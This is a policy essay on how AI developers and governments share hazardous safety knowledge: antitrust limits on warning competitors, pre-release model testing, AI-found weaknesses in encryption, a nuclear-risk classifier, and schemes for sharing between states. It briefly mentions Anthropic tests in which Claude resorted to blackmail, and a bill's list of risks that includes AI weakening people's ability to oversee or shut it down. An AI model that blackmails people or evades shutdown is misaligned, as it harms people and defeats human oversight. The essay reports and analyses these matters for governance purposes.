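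Sharing news of a capability is much harder to justify under the same analysis. Nobody can patch the fact that something is possible, and the Forum's members are in the Goldilocks zone with respect to each other, since they could often build what they had not thought worth trying. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, so applying the idea to commercial rivals goes beyond their argument. A warning may still be worthwhile if it prompts another developer to test for a dangerous ability before releasing a similar model, but it should reveal as little as possible about how the first developer produced that ability.

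### Why lawyers are cautious

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or jointly limit output, as illegal "per se", without examining their effects in each case. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing technical details of jailbreaks would normally fall under the rule of reason and probably be lawful. An agreement to postpone new models could look like a joint limit on output.

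A concern for safety doesn't necessarily make such an agreement lawful under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. An antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that ruling might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition.

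Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* treats sharing vulnerabilities, threat indicators and defensive techniques as safer under antitrust law than discussing model capabilities, release dates, training investment and the pace of development. The Forum's third category therefore carries the most legal risk, and it is also the most useful to a competitor. A careful lawyer would keep release plans and commercial strategy out of the exchange, which would also reduce what can leak.

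The details matter so much that a company's lawyers may need to review each proposed exchange. A busy researcher may then decide that warning a competitor isn't worth the trouble. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that official advice on a specific plan often takes months. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. Even when both agencies approve of an arrangement, a private company can sue.

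The effect shows in the Forum's work on distillation. Meserole, the Forum's director, has testified that its members had to be conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. This fits the reports that they were exchanging information to detect it. Joint countermeasures would be riskier, because competitors that agree to cut off the same reseller could be accused of boycotting it. Asked about the cooperation in April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief would say only that his division monitored such things, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

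There is also evidence that the law is a smaller obstacle than this suggests. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who by then led the Justice Department's antitrust work, offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. None had asked for a meeting, Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported. Just Security's contributors, who helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, call antitrust fears a central deterrent but concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Changing the law would not remove either of these.

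### The cybersecurity precedent and the 2026 bill

Companies once had the same antitrust worry about warning each other of hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from legitimately sharing cybersecurity information. Some companies remained uncertain, and 20 months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private organisations do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other against them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act gave companies' lawyers a clear text to rely on, though it may not have made much new conduct legal.

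Its protection doesn't extend to many of the risks that AI developers now want to discuss. Four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced a similar measure for AI on 23 July 2026. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
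2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health and safety.
4. AI substantially reduces the ability of those responsible for it to oversee, restrict or shut it down.
5. AI improves its own abilities, or those of other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
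6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four states.

The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the restriction they propose. They would not have to wait for approval. The department could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and would have to withhold it from the public.

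A company relying on the exemption would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk. "Exclusively" means that any other purpose must be insubstantial. A company that shared a jailbreak mainly to protect the public, but also to learn how a competitor's safeguards work, could lose its protection if the second motive was substantial. It would therefore be wise to record its reasons at the time. The government could still stop an agreement made in good faith by showing that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

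Companies that receive information would need reasonable internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. This would make it harder for a safety team to pass a competitor's findings to colleagues who develop products. The requirement would do little to prevent theft, because the bill sets no rules on encryption, storage or how many people may read a report. The bill also does not settle which exchanges export control law permits, though Meserole had asked for guidance on this in June.

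The bill's progress is uncertain. U.S. Congress records show that the House referred its version, H.R. 9914, to the Judiciary Committee. The sponsors also tried a quicker route through the annual defence bill. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. The two chambers then had to negotiate a common text. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they might release it within days. Until they do, it is unclear whether the exemption has survived.

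### The case against an exemption

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

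Smaller technology companies have raised similar concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that developers that help decide how safe a model must be before release also influence whether their competitors' models qualify. This concern now applies to a specific plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

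The bill's ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to the exchange of information and assistance. For joint delays, the safeguards are the notice, the burden of proof and the possibility of an injunction. A leading company could honestly believe that a three-month delay was necessary for safety and still benefit from it more than a start-up running out of money would.

An exemption is hardest to justify for ordinary warnings about vulnerabilities. Official guidance modelled on the 2014 statement would probably satisfy most lawyers and would be easier to revise than an exemption. It would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, though Mondaq notes that courts might find it persuasive. An exemption is easier to justify for coordinated limits on release, because one developer limiting release alone does little to prevent distillation, and guidance cannot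 make an illegal agreement legal. However, such limits are also the kind of cooperation most open to abuse.

### When developers keep safety research to themselves

Other critics complain that AI companies share too little safety research and that talk of hazards gives them a respectable excuse for withholding it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of publishing work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished.

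Neither account proves that a company suppressed an important finding for commercial reasons. Writing a paper takes time, and many results are too small to be worth the effort. But companies do have an incentive not to publish. When Anthropic published tests in which its Claude model resorted to blackmail, much of the press vilified Claude, while developers that published no such tests escaped the criticism. Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that makers of self-driving cars were also reluctant to share crash data, partly because they regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage.

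The Forum's exchange spares its members some of the drawbacks of this secrecy, but it doesn't reach universities or most smaller companies. It could even lead a company to publish less, if the company comes to feel that it has met its duty to everyone else by telling five competitors.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a review committee with an outside expert and an auditable record. Such a committee is one way to tell whether a company is withholding research because it is hazardous or to protect a commercial advantage. Another is to let a trusted intermediary read the full work and decide which details are safe to release. In September, Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access much like an employee's. If their remit covered unpublished research, they could serve the same purpose by reporting how many safety findings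 a company was withholding, and on what grounds, without disclosing the findings.

A company that withholds a jailbreak from the public because attackers would use it should still be willing to warn other developers whose models have the same flaw. Refusing suggests a commercial motive. The security reason for secrecy should weaken once everyone affected has installed a fix, so a review date would expose a company that kept extending the restriction after that.

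These tests work badly for safety methods that also improve a model's abilities, some of which may come from research on supervising AI at tasks too difficult for people to check. Withholding such a method both protects a developer's lead and limits the spread of a capability, and the developer's own staff may not be able to say which reason decided the matter. Shevlane and Dafoe advise comparing several forms of disclosure instead of choosing between disclosing everything and disclosing nothing. The developer could publish evidence of a safety problem and the test that reveals it, share the remedy with other developers under the Forum's limits on use, and withhold the code that makes training more efficient.

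## What developers tell governments: pre-release testing and the encryption findings

A developer that would not tell competitors about a finding may still report it to a government, which employs people with security clearances and can order its own agencies to act. Governments also ask to examine new models before release. In both cases, sensitive knowledge reaches officials who are used to keeping secrets, but some work for agencies that could exploit it.

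### What testers receive before a release

The United States set up its AI safety institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes civilian technical standards. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine their new models before and after release. The institute would test the models' abilities and risks and advise the companies on improving safety, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British institute shared the results with the American one.

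Testers usually send prompts to a model that runs on the developer's own computers. They see its answers but never hold the weights, so a careless tester could leak transcripts but not the model itself. A serious test requires more access than ordinary customers get. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI described what they had provided. Anthropic had given the two institutes early versions of its safeguards, documents on how they worked and where they were weak, and the scores its filters assigned to the testers' prompts. OpenAI had let British testers read the reasoning of its safety monitors, and had switched off some protections so that the testers could examine the rest.

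This access helped the testers find serious flaws. CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user, which together could have let an attacker take over the user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But a tester who knows how a safeguard works and where it fails knows most of what an attacker would want to know, and each test adds another vulnerability report to protect.

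Confidentiality agreements are the usual protection for this material, and they can limit what evaluators publish as well as what they pass on. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. In exchange for sensitive information about the model, METR had to let OpenAI's legal and communications staff review and approve its public report. An evaluator with less access might have been free to publish without approval, but it would have known less about the model. METR disclosed OpenAI's power over the report, which readers need to know about.

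Tests on classified subjects need a different arrangement, because the questions are secret too. A nuclear weapons expert's questions about particular design problems reveal which problems matter, and a developer hosting the model could read them. Anthropic therefore put a version of Claude into a Top Secret computing environment, where government specialists with clearances could question it. This protected the questions, but it put a copy of the model outside the protection of Anthropic's own systems.

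### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, and an accord followed in September. By October the arrangements amounted to what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto AI model licensing system", although the administration had not published the framework behind them. According to Conner, the public could not tell which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it bars developers from sharing models with other governments.

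If the framework bars such sharing, Britain's institute could no longer test American models before release, as it did in 2024. Fewer people would then have early access, which lowers the risk of a leak, but the developer would lose a second team looking for flaws. If the framework allows the sharing, a developer that cannot read it might still refuse the institute access as a precaution. Publishing that one rule would let developers know whether they can share, without revealing anything about a model.

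The system may already be stricter in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he did not name them or give the reasons.

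### From private reports to a public warning

Much of internet security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve without a secret key. Cryptographers have expected since the 1990s that a large quantum computer would solve some of these problems. NIST has therefore issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, and governments had been planning a gradual move to it. American and British authorities aimed to finish by the start of 2031.

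VandeHei reports that private discussions began in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal it.

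The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and asked them to leave any further research to a small team working closely with it. Compartmentalising the research in this way reduces the number of people who could leak the findings, but also leaves fewer people to work out how serious they are. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

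The public first heard rumours about something else. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. Two days later an Anthropic security engineer posted a link to a new review group's website, which set off speculation that somebody had broken a major cipher. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the engineer then had to explain that his post was not an announcement.

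On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, found that the main result posed no practical threat to those standards. In a statement carried by Mediafax's *AI-ul Anthropic a descoperit o metodă de atac asupra criptării viitorului*, Anthropic said it was publishing the full proofs "so that others can test the work".

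The official warning came on 2 December. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Cyber Director said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptography currently in use". In consultation with the companies, they assessed that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

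The NSA also told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. According to the summary of its guidance in iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, operators should list every place they use cryptography, update their servers, reissue the certificates that prove a system's identity, and isolate and monitor anything they cannot upgrade. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed the guidance that day.

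The agencies' statements did not reassure everyone. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets and ended with the government and the companies coordinating their statements.

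### What the companies found and what they withheld

In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics. They affect everyone who uses these methods, however carefully they wrote their programs, whereas a flaw in one company's software would need only a patch from that company.

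The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and the statement names no affected algorithm. Even the dates could help a rival, which could compare them with the release dates of later models to estimate how capable a model has to be to make the same discoveries. The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

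According to the statement, these weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. Nobody had broken RSA-2048, a widely used older method, according to Faisal's account of the New York Times report.

One report appears to conflict with this. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common encryption method based on elliptic curves, was broken. But he added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. They may call a method broken when an attack is faster than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impractical. P-256 could be broken in that sense without anyone having read a message. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed that it is affected.

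The statement doesn't mention the request to pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still running tests. That is reasonable, but the companies may have accepted part of the request, because they could test new models for this ability without trying to extend the attacks they already have.

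### How much the warning gave away

A public warning prompts defenders to act quickly, but it also alerts rivals that there is something to find. The encryption case is an unusually clear test of this idea hazard because the government and the companies published a warning while trying to conceal the discovery behind it.

Within hours of the warning, outsiders began to infer what it had left out. That day, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the methods the NSA wanted operators to look for with those it accepted as stopgaps. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a family that includes P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than thought, and that the attack needed no quantum computer. He also noted that the NSA now accepted a widely available combination of old and new methods that it had previously advised against, and he took this as a sign of urgency.

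Valsorda maintains cryptographic software and used only public documents, so a foreign intelligence agency could have reached the same conclusion. He may be wrong, but if he is right, the guidance narrowed the search from all the cryptography in use to one family of methods. The NSA could have avoided this by telling everyone to abandon all the older methods equally. But operators who could not upgrade immediately would then have had no advice on which old methods to fall back on, and some might have chosen the weak ones.

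A rival would also have learned that AI can find the weakness, and the 5 December statement added that two companies had separately found it or something like it. The second fact would probably do more to encourage a rival deciding whether to spend a lot of computing power on the search. It also suggests that the findings will not stay secret for long. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had similar models and resources, so their success does not show that a weaker developer could soon do the same.

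The defensive benefit is easier to observe. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems* reported that Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, moved its deadline for the switch from 2029 to 2027, with most critical systems due by the end of March. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

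Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is a better test of the public warning than those three companies, because they had private information and nobody had told Mozilla what the discoveries were. In *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, Mozilla's engineers assumed that well-resourced states might now be able to break at least one widely used encryption method. They sped up their plans and began changing which older methods Firefox prefers when a website lacks post-quantum encryption. Just over half of Firefox's secure connections already used post-quantum encryption. A warning without technical details was therefore enough to make a capable defender act, though the hints in the guidance probably helped Mozilla choose its interim measures.

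Whether the warning reduces the danger depends on how much it speeds up an organisation's migration and a rival's discovery of a practical attack. If the rival would otherwise succeed before the migration is complete, the warning shortens the period of exposure when it brings the migration forward by more than it brings the discovery forward. The table assumes that a rival would find the attack at the start of 2028 without the warning, or six months earlier with it. Six months is Cottier's estimate of how much knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind.

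| Organisation's date for finishing the move | Exposure without the warning | Exposure with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from the end of 2029 to the end of 2027 | 24 months | 6 months |
| Moves from the start of 2031 to the start of 2029 | 36 months | 18 months |
| Stays at the start of 2031 | 36 months | 42 months |

The first row roughly fits Cloudflare, and the last fits an organisation that ignores the warning or can't afford to act on it. Hospitals and small local governments seem more likely than large technology companies to be in the last group. The people harmed by a warning may therefore not be the ones who benefit from it, which is a good reason to follow it with money and technical help.

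Faster migration cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Whoever eventually finds a practical attack will be able to read anything they recorded before an organisation switched, so a warning that speeds up the discovery exposes those messages sooner. But migrating a month earlier protects an extra month of new messages. Old recordings matter less for signatures, which prove that a message or software update is genuine, because a forger generally needs the attack while others still trust the signature.

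The findings can also leak through the models that produced them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes the risk that thieves will take code-breaking methods from the companies. But someone who stole the right model might not need the written methods, because they could ask it to find the weaknesses again, now knowing that it can. Securing the research notes would have been enough if only a few people could repeat the discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

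### Detecting dangerous nuclear questions without sharing nuclear secrets

Sensitive knowledge can also pass from a government to a developer. Anthropic wanted to recognise when somebody was asking Claude for help with a nuclear weapon, but its staff could not be sure which technical questions were dangerous. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, could judge that, but much of what it knows is classified, and explaining exactly why a question is dangerous could reveal part of the answer.

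Anthropic also had information to protect. It had promised its users privacy, so it could not simply give their conversations to government experts to label.

The partners described their solution in August 2025. NNSA specialists had spent about a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They used that work to list risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation from a harmless one about topics such as power stations or medical isotopes. They kept the list's sensitivity low enough for Anthropic's technical staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into instructions for a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, and generated hundreds of artificial conversations to test the classifier. The NNSA's experts checked the labels, and Anthropic revised the instructions where the classifier had gone wrong.

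This gave Anthropic the experts' conclusions without the weapons knowledge behind them, such as weapon designs. Anthropic did not have to send the NNSA any real users' conversations for the tests.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but the test was small. If it included 100 harmless conversations, for example, the real false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects would produce 30,000 false alarms.

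Anthropic then used the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. It flagged messages from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic handled these by adding a second step that summarised flagged conversations in groups, which made it clearer that people were discussing current events.

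The exchange still carries some risk, because a person who can tell when the classifier has flagged a question can try many variations and gradually work out the list. Anthropic therefore has a reason not to tell users which phrase caused a flag. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, argued in Wired in October 2025 that probing a model which had never been trained on sensitive nuclear material would not show whether the probes were thorough. Anthropic's results do not resolve this objection, because they measure how well the classifier follows the experts' list, not whether the list is complete. Khlaaf was also uneasy about private companies gaining access to national security information.

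The NSA used much the same technique in December 2026, when it published instructions for defenders without publishing the discovery behind them. Unlike the NNSA, which could give its list to a few known people, the NSA had to address everyone who runs a vulnerable system, including its adversaries.

### Who checks the companies and the agencies

Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the encryption findings left the public dependent on people it cannot question. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private findings. As he understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. He fears that people without solid information will panic, rush changes that need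 careful testing, and bring down important systems.

Soghoian also points to a conflict of interest at the NSA, which protects American systems but also employs mathematicians to break other people's codes. Outsiders cannot tell whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses and kept quiet in order to use them. The government decides whether to disclose software flaws it discovers through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian considers this process biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

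The reply is that secrecy served the public here. Publishing the findings in the summer could have given attackers a method while almost everyone was still vulnerable. The companies told the government privately, which gave it time to prepare guidance, and the agencies issued a public warning within months. VandeHei compares the NSA's checks on models to "a secret regulatory regime" but calls the handling of the encryption findings "smart, proactive thinking". The NSA may also be the only US agency with the staff to test the strongest models for code-breaking, so a rule that excluded it would leave the testing to less capable people.

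That is a good reason to keep the method secret and to delay briefly before warning the public, but not to conceal the rules. The administration could publish the framework, or the number of models it has delayed and the broad reasons, without helping anyone attack a cipher. Outsiders now have no way to find out whether it has delayed a model for a poor reason, such as favouring one company over another.

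The lattice papers suggest how outsiders could check the findings themselves. Anthropic gave drafts to outside cryptographers, and the review panel published its own assessment. The hidden findings are more dangerous, so the panel would need to keep the details secret, but it could still say publicly whether the official description is accurate and whether the migration is going fast enough. It could also recommend a date for naming the affected methods. If Valsorda has guessed those methods correctly, the case for withholding their names is already weak, because the rivals most able to use the information can read his article, while less expert defenders still don't know what to replace first.

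## Sharing between states: two schemes for deciding what to disclose

A government that has tested an unreleased AI model has information that other governments want. Most of them have no leading developer at home and depend on the American and British AI safety institutes for early information. Rival states want it too, because an accident with one country's model can do damage in another. In both cases, the government with the information has to decide how much to share, and some of that information belongs to the companies that let it test their models.

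### Thurnherr's two tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should share with the rest of the Network.

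Common testing methods would spare companies from meeting ten different sets of demands, and would give them less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Sharing would also let other institutes build on early findings instead of repeating the work. The main risk is that each additional recipient can leak what it receives. If a company's secrets leaked, the company might also stop giving its home institute information that the institute has no power to demand.

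Once something seems worth sharing, Thurnherr applies two tests:

1. Could it include sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security, for example through misuse?

If both answers are no, the item is a "no brainer" and the institute shares it by default. If either answer is a clear yes, it is "high trust" information, which the institute keeps from the Network but might still share with a particular ally. Everything else is a "gray area", where the institute decides case by case.

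| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| No brainers | Lessons on running an institute, standards for testing models and managing risk, definitions of an AI incident, general testing software |
| Gray area | Unfinished safety research, forecasts of future abilities, detailed test methods, results for models already on sale |
| High trust | Results and access before a model's release, developers' reports of security breaches, model weights, algorithmic secrets |

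Comparing testing software with detailed test methods shows how the scheme works. Inspect, the British institute's software, lets a partner run any questions it chooses, so sharing it reveals little about dangerous abilities. A complete test method may include elicitation techniques, which would help a criminal as much as a tester.

### One set of results, before and after release

Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased American model and finds that it can complete a simulated attack on a company network that no earlier model could complete. The developer hasn't announced the model, and competitors could learn from the score what it will soon be selling, so the answer to the first test is yes. The answer to the second test is also yes, because a hostile state could learn from a leak which line of research is worth pursuing. These answers make the results high trust information.

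Competitors might also respond by taking more risks. According to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a developer that learns of a rival's coming product may rush out its own, and one that finds it has fallen behind may sacrifice safety to catch up.

After release, anyone can buy access and measure much of the model's ability, so the results move into the gray area. They could still do harm, because the institute may have tested a version without safeguards or used elicitation techniques that customers lack. Sharing them without the developer's agreement could also damage the institute's relationship with the developer. Thurnherr therefore thinks the level of detail matters. The institute could tell its partners that the model had crossed an agreed danger threshold, or give them the score, and still withhold the prompts and transcripts.

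The scheme works less well when release is gradual. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected companies but not to the public, and it is unclear whether results for such a model count as pre-release or post-release. The scheme also requires the institute to withhold results before release, when partner governments could make most use of them because they still have time to prepare.

Sharing a secret with one ally instead of the whole group reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't remove it. If each institute has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 90% with two institutes and 60% with all ten members. An institute can also choose the ally with the most expertise to contribute. The British and American institutes had already worked as a pair to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and the UK AI Security Institute announced the results in November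 2024.

Both tests measure only harm. Thurnherr assumes that sharing an item would be useful, so the tests do not distinguish a vital warning from a mildly interesting result. She presents the scheme as provisional and says that future work should split its broad categories into finer ones.

### Cooperating with a rival

In Thurnherr's scheme, the danger is mostly that a friendly institute will accidentally disclose something. When a state shares knowledge with a rival, the rival may use it against that state. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which Thurnherr co-wrote, examines when cooperation might still be worthwhile.

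There are precedents for sharing safety knowledge between countries. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. In AI safety research, American scientists have co-authored papers with Chinese scientists more often than with those from any other foreign country since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

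Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

1. The work advances the global frontier, so that AI becomes more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
2. The work helps the rival more than it helps the state sharing the knowledge, and so narrows its lead.
3. The work exposes sensitive information about something else. For example, two states can't jointly estimate how badly an AI-driven cyberattack would damage a network without describing the network.
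4. The work gives the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both states will use.

The first two can lead to different decisions. A state that cares mainly about its lead might accept an advance that helped both sides equally, while one that fears the technology itself might not want the research done at all, even by its own scientists.

They then apply the four risks to four areas of research.

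| Research area | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Designing a check may require details of chips or data centres, and a partner could build in a way to cheat | Better suited to cooperation |
| Protocols and best practices | Detailed practices may touch on national security, and states may bend standards to suit their own industries | Better suited to cooperation |
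| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software can also serve capability research, and a partner could misuse or sabotage them | More difficult |
| Evaluations | Tests may need elicitation techniques, secret knowledge of weapons or privileged access to models | More difficult |

They don't advise rivals to avoid the last two. Rivals could still work together to develop tests for false or biased answers, or to study what makes any test reliable, without using secret material.

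### Why checking a claim reveals less than investigating a model

Verification suits sharing between states because it starts from a claim that the other side has already heard. An investigator has to find out what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier checks the claim that the developer trained a particular model on a particular dataset. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, though the verifier may see more while reaching it.

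Suppose two states agree to cap the computing power used to train any model. They need a meter that neither can tamper with, but they don't need to know each other's training methods. Building the meter together helps, since neither would trust one that the other had built alone. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first.

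Shared protocols do well for a different reason. They mostly contain what everyone already knows. Two governments can agree that developers should test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, without discussing any test questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a protocol is easier to agree on if it specifies the result developers must achieve and leaves the method to them.

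By contrast, some evaluations consist almost entirely of secret detail. In a test of nuclear weapons knowledge, the questions themselves are sensitive. Removing them would make the test safe to share, but it could no longer measure that knowledge.

The favourable verdict on verification applies to research on the mechanisms, and using them may be riskier. An inspector who visits a data centre to count the chips can also see how its owner protects it. Many of the tools are also immature. Bucknall and colleagues say work on verifying the use of computing power is at an early stage, and think formal proofs about a model's behaviour are still inadequate for large language models. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, to guard against hidden ways to cheat.

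### Where the two schemes disagree or run out

Thurnherr would share evaluation software by default, while Bucknall and colleagues put infrastructure among the more difficult areas. Most of this disagreement comes from the word "infrastructure", which Bucknall and colleagues use for shared supercomputers as well as software. They too regard general tools such as Inspect as low-risk.

The more important difference is the recipient each scheme is meant for. Thurnherr's scheme has no test for sabotage, which matters little among allies but a great deal between rivals. Bucknall and colleagues give less attention to whether developers would keep cooperating with their own government. An American company might stop talking to the British institute if its findings, even harmless ones, reached Beijing. A government dealing with a rival would need to apply Thurnherr's first test as well as assess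 the four risks.

Both schemes depend on how much detail an item contains, but neither has a rule for when a general standard becomes a sensitive method. Bucknall and colleagues give an example of how little detail a sensitive method can contain. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. An official could easily have classed the instruction as harmless advice on how to run a test.

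The hardest case for both is a safety technique that also improves capability, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under Thurnherr's second test, the technique could advance capabilities if it leaked, so an institute that had kept it secret would not share it with the Network, leaving other countries' models less safe than they could be. Bucknall and colleagues recognise the problem and call the capability gain a "capability externality", but they set out to compare risks and don't weigh them against the benefits of a particular technique.

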